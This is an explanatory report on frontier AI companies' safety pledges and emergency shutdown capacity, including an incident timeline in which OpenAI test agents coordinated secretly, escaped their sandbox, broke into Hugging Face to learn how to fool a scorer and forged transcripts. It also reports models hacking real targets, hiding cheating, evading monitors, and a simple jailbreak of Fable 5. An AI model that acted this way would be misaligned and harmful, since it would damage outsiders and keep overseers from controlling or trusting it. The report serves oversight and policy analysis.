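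Nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that the pace in October was about twice that of a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Any value in that range was compatible with the evidence, so Anthropic would have to use judgement to decide when it had reached the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same assessment and thought the company had already crossed it.

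Anthropic's first response was to disclose the determination in an amendment to its share prospectus, where it wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. The policy's plans for this threshold include stronger security, systematic tests of whether models are aligned, and a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

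Twenty days later, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes Amodei at length. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This was a real but partial halt, which the policy did not require.

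Other companies have avoided the problem by not reaching their thresholds. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its comparable research-automation levels as not reached. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build its own successors. Both statements can be true, because early signs need not amount to a critical level. OpenAI stopped a research model in July 2026, but only after a break-in, when the harm had already started.

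### Critics and defenders

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. Its central sentence is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that suits it. Their main evidence was the February 2026 revision that removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

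The letter's signatories are an unusual mix, which affects how much weight the list carries. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down can agree that a company has broken its word, but they would not agree on what it should do next. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

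The dates support the critics' narrow charge. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before it declared its research threshold met, so nobody will learn whether it would have followed the old rule. Before Claude Opus 4 appeared, the company had also dropped a smaller commitment, made in its 2023 policy, to define its tests for the next danger level before training a model at the current one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further and says Anthropic has shed a "veneer of safety" that served as marketing. She thinks the policy was misdirected from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the ordinary harm that chatbots already do.

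Anthropic responds in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and has always been open about the risks. The best evidence for this defence is the outside review by METR, which has not been lenient. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic invited METR back and gave it more access.

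As a condition of that access, Anthropic could redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. Zvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its own power to request a review of the August report.

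The two sides are largely talking about different promises. Companies, at least the highest-ranked ones, have mostly kept their promises to test, report and add safeguards, and they introduced the protections of 2025 when their policies called for them. Showing that the pledges caused these protections is harder, since a company that sells to hospitals and banks has its own reasons to keep its product from explaining nerve agents. Companies have done worse on the promise to stop, which the leading ones loosened before it had made any of them give up a product.

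### What can enforce a voluntary pledge

Whatever force the Seoul commitments have must come from people who can make a broken promise expensive.

Concern for reputation is the most obvious pressure on companies to keep their pledges, but it works unevenly because companies that promise more give critics more to quote. Anthropic, which ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index, attracted a public letter from Nobel laureates, while Mistral, which ranks last, attracted nothing comparable. If critics mainly target companies that made detailed promises and then weakened them, cautious legal departments will advise making fewer promises. Scorecards reduce this problem a little because they also include companies that stay silent.

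Employees know more than outsiders and are difficult to replace. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). A resignation can embarrass a company and frighten its recruiters, but it also means losing someone who might have objected to the next decision from inside. Resigning helps only if people can speak afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee from criticising the company.

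Investors could in principle demand that a company honour its pledges, or refuse to fund it. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a signatory of the November statement, urged them to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the flotation still raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The new shareholders cannot outvote management. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want them to abandon a costly delay, so whether it serves safety depends on what the founders and trustees want.

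Going public gave Anthropic good reason to describe its risks exactly, because buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes how staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission may also press a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. Anthropic's wording changed with each version of the filing. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and on 10 November it said the threshold had been met. No published evidence shows that the regulator asked for these changes. The same law also encourages companies to list every conceivable danger, and Anthropic's filing contains about 94 pages of risk factors. A warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but it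 does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

Consumer law offers another route, because US federal and state authorities can act against companies that deceive the public. In 2026, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and asked a court to hold its chief executive personally liable. The case, described in the Generative AI Newsletter, concerned harm to a child. Consumer law is harder to apply to a safety framework. A prosecutor could show a court that a company falsely claimed to have tested a model, but a company that wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" and then carried on has probably made no false statement.

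Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines for those that do not. Developers may still change a framework if they publish the change and explain it. Anthropic gave its reasons for its February revision, so the revision would have been lawful.

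## Noticing in time that a system must be stopped

A company can usually take weeks to decide whether to release a model, but it has far less time in an emergency shutdown, which cannot begin until someone realises that a running system is doing harm. The best-documented case of a developer realising too late is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier and let the work continue.

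### From the first signs to the last checkpoint

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. The first signs of trouble had appeared earlier, during training. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and its times are in UTC.

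| Date, 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared internal service; reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
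| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and found exposed logins for Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
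| 20 July | | OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test and linked its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | | Staff reported all work with the research model's family shut down and locked away the weights |
| 25 July | | OpenAI ended all training and inference for the main model and those derived from it |
| 29 July | | Staff found one more checkpoint and shut it down |

The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

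| Counting from | Days to the 19 July alert | Days to the last shutdown, 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices the notes and internet access, about 26 May | 54 | 64 |
| First security alert, 27 June | 22 | 32 |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 11 | 21 |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 | 18 |
| Alert of 19 July | – | 10 |

Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems, but OpenAI's monitoring never did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had found and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, language models sorted the company's security data, and a combination of signals pointed to an intruder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

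The alert two days later concerned agents attacking OpenAI's research systems. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, after they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had found an OpenAI server's address in their own evidence. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

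On 19 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the first run five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their sandbox and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its assigned hacking task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

The shutdown continued after the test ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six processes that the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then cut off outbound network access for its research sandboxes and began rebuilding the damaged systems. It later moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and started changing their encryption keys. A second model in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already being sold to customers, who kept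 their access throughout.

OpenAI's response eventually extended to models that were not involved in the incident. The company disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

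### Why the June alert changed nothing

On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the shared service as a message board, then let the test continue.

OpenAI has not explained that advice. A likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so responders who learned that the activity came from one had an innocent explanation for it. But knowing the source did not show that the agents were staying inside the test, and the responders already had evidence that they were not.

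In May, one team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realize that agents were coordinating through the service. They treated the incident as a software security flaw. They closed the known hole, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later with the same models, which had learned in training to look for such holes. The agents were back on the internet within a day.

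### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

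Most of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check.

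Shutting down a few agents would not have ended the attack. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents coordinated the break-in. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them, but they don't know which. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI had not yet decided to stop it.

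OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Those questions excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators therefore could not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

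It needed that access because three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days on site. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. The figures for scale are probably sound, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and identified who wrote nearly all of them. Their accounts of individual agents' motives deserve more caution.

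### Rogue AI or poor engineering

Much of the evidence supports blaming the way OpenAI ran its tests rather than a rogue AI. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a shared service, set them impossible tasks and allowed some of them to work for days. It left out the safeguards that its customers get. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

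Poor engineering explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they carried on. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went ahead to pursue its goal. Others read the same message board, described the plan as unethical and refused to join, so the faulty setup did not determine what each agent did. OpenAI's training also contributed, because it had rewarded earlier versions of the model for breaking out of their assigned tools to finish a job.

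The dispute changes little for someone deciding whether to stop the agents, because Hugging Face lost the same data whichever explanation is right. If poor engineering is the main cause, companies should expect to need an emergency stop more often, because misconfigured systems are common and machines with secret plans may be rare. The other incidents of that summer support this expectation.

### Other incidents that summer

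Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that after the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. A misconfiguration had left the test environment, supplied by the security firm Irregular, connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research prototype stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

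OpenAI's models got out of an Irregular test environment in a similar way. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website it mistook for part of the exercise. In the following weeks, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

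The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran one hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in ten runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. In the most serious attempt, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the agents' actions, and contained the incident within about an hour.

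AISI was more cautious than OpenAI about restarting. It paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. OpenAI had restarted two days after opening its security incident in July.

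### What a working trigger needs

These cases suggest that noticing danger and acting on it require records that the agents cannot change, a named person authorised to stop the system, a rule that favours stopping, and a list of everything that is running.

The agents in July worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer, and they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. All they saw were small, obvious trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. OpenAI wrote that no manipulation it observed had affected the logs its monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. A developer can avoid the problem by recording activity on machines that the agents cannot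 reach. OpenAI had not fully separated its monitoring from the agents, since the secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for its security-monitoring sensors.

Operators cannot rely on asking agents what they have done. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

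Even good records help only if someone with the power to act reads them. In May, the team that saw the warning signs was not the team that later handled the incident. In June, the on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI has not disclosed any rule on who should have made the decision. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Authority over restarts matters as much as authority to stop a run. Somebody approved the restart of 7 July, and a person who had May's observations and the authority to refuse might have prevented the break-in.

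OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. If OpenAI had ranked unusual network scanning among its most severe alerts, this rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have ranked it that high.

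Pausing the agents an hour after they first stole data from Hugging Face would have prevented most of the damage there. They first extracted data from one of its servers at 04:38 on 11 July and posted working credentials on their message board 26 minutes later, so the pause would have come too late to protect those credentials. But they did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07, more than ten hours after such a pause. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, though both measures will sometimes stop harmless work.

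The checkpoint that staff missed until 29 July shows why a developer needs a list of running copies. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload, which suggests that responders had no single control like this in July. The list should also cover material that agents leave behind. On 19 July, a different research model in a separate test found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access, which ending every agent from the first test would not have prevented.

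### Models are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The remedy also depends on future models being equally open.

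In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also plan more without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

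AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which are not counted as attempts, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

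Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to alter its reasoning in specified ways, it complied 60.9% of the time for texts of roughly a thousand tokens (fragments of words), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models of Astra's class use tools, but these monitors have no text to check when a model writes no reasoning. The company is looking into alternatives, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

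A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when there is plenty of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's first explanation would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

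Ordinary security alarms do not depend on what a model writes. They detected the agents at OpenAI on 19 July through unusual use of credentials, and at AISI on 28 July through data leaving the network. Both alarms came after the agents had acted against outsiders.

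## Switching off a model that its developer runs

A developer that hosts its own model can cut the connection between users and the model at several points. Depending on the point, this affects a single customer or everyone.

### From the user to the weights

A software firm might use an agent to check its code every night and repair faults. The agent's software sends a request over the internet that names a model and includes an access key, a long password that identifies the customer. The developer's computers check the key and the account behind it, screen the request for forbidden content, and route it to one of many servers that hold a copy of the model in memory. The server calculates an answer and sends it back to the firm's machine, where the agent's software acts on it. If the firm bought access through a cloud company, that company's systems handle some of these steps.

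| Where to cut | What stops | How selective it is | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | All requests from one customer | One person or organisation | The customer's own software, which may also have accounts with other AI companies |
| Access key | Requests that carry the key | One program or team | Anything that uses the customer's other keys |
| Cloud reseller | Requests that arrive through that company | One customer, region or model | Direct sales and other resellers |
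| Routing | Requests that name one model | One model, for some customers or all | Other models, and servers that still hold the withdrawn one |
| Inference servers | Every copy on those machines, including any that the developer's staff use | Low, because one server handles many customers | The stored weights, from which staff can restart the model |
| Stored weights | The loading of new copies | One model or checkpoint | Copies already in a server's memory, until someone ends them |

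A developer can stop a customer who misuses a model by blocking the customer's account or API key. If the model itself is the problem, staff have to stop routing requests to it or shut it down on the servers. Data centres commonly use software that restarts failed processes automatically, so the model's processes may restart if staff end them without changing that software's instructions.

The developer does not control all of these points. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offered Claude Fable 5 through both its Bedrock service and a separate Claude Platform (AWS, 2026). Bedrock customers generate their keys in AWS's console, so Anthropic needs Amazon's help to shut them out. Anthropic also lets administrators at customers on its business plans decide which Fable models their staff can use.

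None of these cuts stops the agent's surrounding software, which runs on the customer's machine. When a request fails, that software tries again, gives up or sends the request to a different model, depending on what its programmer chose. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, Cosmic, which sells website-management software, moved every agent that used the model to Claude Opus 4.8 with no downtime. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned, unless a customer switched them back.

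Falling back to a slightly weaker model helps a customer whose agent writes web pages, but in an emergency it would let a harmful agent continue with its notes, logins and half-finished plan. If a Cosmic agent's model is unavailable when a scheduled run is due, the software logs a failure and skips that run but keeps the schedule. Switching off the model also doesn't reverse payments or recall emails that the agent has already sent.

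Stopping an agent therefore usually means revoking its access to other systems. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product can presumably block only credentials it manages, not a password the agent had stolen elsewhere.

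### Slowing, narrowing and replacing

Developers can also throttle a model without withdrawing it, by limiting how much each customer can use it in a given period. Companies routinely do this to share out scarce chips. When Fable 5 returned in July, most paying subscribers could at first use up to half their weekly allowance on it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A similar limit would slow an agent that sends thousands of requests and give staff time to investigate, but it would do little against an attacker who needs only one good answer.

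A developer can also disable a single capability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to the model and block four kinds of work: offensive hacking, a large share of sensitive biology, attempts to copy the model by collecting its outputs, and some tasks in building advanced AI. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so they may block a request because of text the user did not type.

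A blocked request can go to an older model. Anthropic's apps do this by default, sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Businesses that connect their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard web code for success along with a reason for stopping, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat a refusal as a finished job.

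Replacing a model works well when only that model is failing. On 16 July 2026, Fable 5 began failing in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, because of a fault at its supplier. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports a peak error rate of about 31% and notes that users could avoid the fault by picking another model or letting Copilot choose one.

Governments could use a similar range of measures. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards, tighter access and more logging for a moderate one, and temporary restrictions if users can get round the safeguards on a high-risk capability. He would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. He cites the June suspension as an example of what happens without such graduated measures.

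### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. AWS customers lost access to Fable 5 after three days, although AWS had promised in *Claude Fable 5* that the model would not reach end of life before June 2027 and that they would have at least six months to move off it.

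The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter "did not order a general public shutdown", as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, so Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users' locations were a poor guide, because the order covered a Canadian visiting Chicago but not an American living in Toronto. Staff of several nationalities may also share one business account.

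A company can treat a group of users differently only if it has recorded the facts that identify them. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality. Anthropic might therefore be able to carry out a similar order more selectively in future.

The suspension reached customers over several hours. Two outage-tracking services kept copies of the companies' notices, Pulsetic in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) contains a notice from a web-hosting firm that resold access to Fable 5. Times are Eastern.

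| Time | Event | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | – |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 pm | Simon Willison's script loses access to Fable 5 | 4 h 38 min |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |
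| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 19 days |

Willison's script is better evidence of when customers lost access than a notice is, because a company may not cut customers off at the same time it notifies them. HSF Kramer reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. If that period began when the letter arrived, it ended at 6:51 pm, and the script was still getting answers three hours later.

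A withdrawal within five hours is fast for a product that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. That time included reading the letter, deciding how to comply and contacting resellers. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from all its Copilot products the same day and left Anthropic's other models in place. But five hours could be far too long in an emergency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later were sharing stolen passwords within half an hour of first taking data.

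The suspension was also an easy test, because the order restricted only who could use the models. Neither model resisted, no agent was hiding copies, and the company cooperated despite its objections. Anthropic developed and tested new safeguards for Fable 5 while customers had no access, so the model was presumably still running inside the company. The case is good evidence that a developer and its resellers can cut off customer access quickly, but it does not show how well Anthropic could stop every running copy or secure the weights.

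On 26 June, the government allowed a partial return. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This made sense because Anthropic could admit a short list of known organisations without checking every user's nationality.

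### What the jailbreak exposed

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found one for Fable 5. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The government's case, as Rozenshtein (2026) summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. This account comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export controls a last resort.

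Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it had then tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

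Anthropic also gave the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity because defenders find and fix flaws every day.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence that this demonstration gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside expert, and the government has published no technical case to check them against. Officials could reasonably worry that a method that works on harmless code might also work on a more dangerous task, where Fable 5 is much better than Haiku. Anthropic replies that the method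 was narrow. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin.

The remedy was milder than a shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced Amazon's result in Anthropic's tests, so the fix achieved little if that result was the danger. It makes more sense as a precaution against anything else the technique might have drawn out of the stronger model.

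Accounts differ on whether anyone offered Anthropic this remedy before the shutdown. Sacks said officials had asked the company to fix the flaw. According to Rostoum, Anthropic replied that it had received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, and that nobody had genuinely asked it to cooperate.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law usually covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries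 such as China and Russia. The department can do this by writing to a single company, without the public consultation that a general rule would need.

Export law is difficult to apply to a hosted model because the customer receives only text and never the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

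Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless finds the government's position plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers about how to attack a computer system might qualify. But that argument would support controls only on dangerous answers. To justify cutting foreigners off from harmless answers too, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from dangerous ones. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

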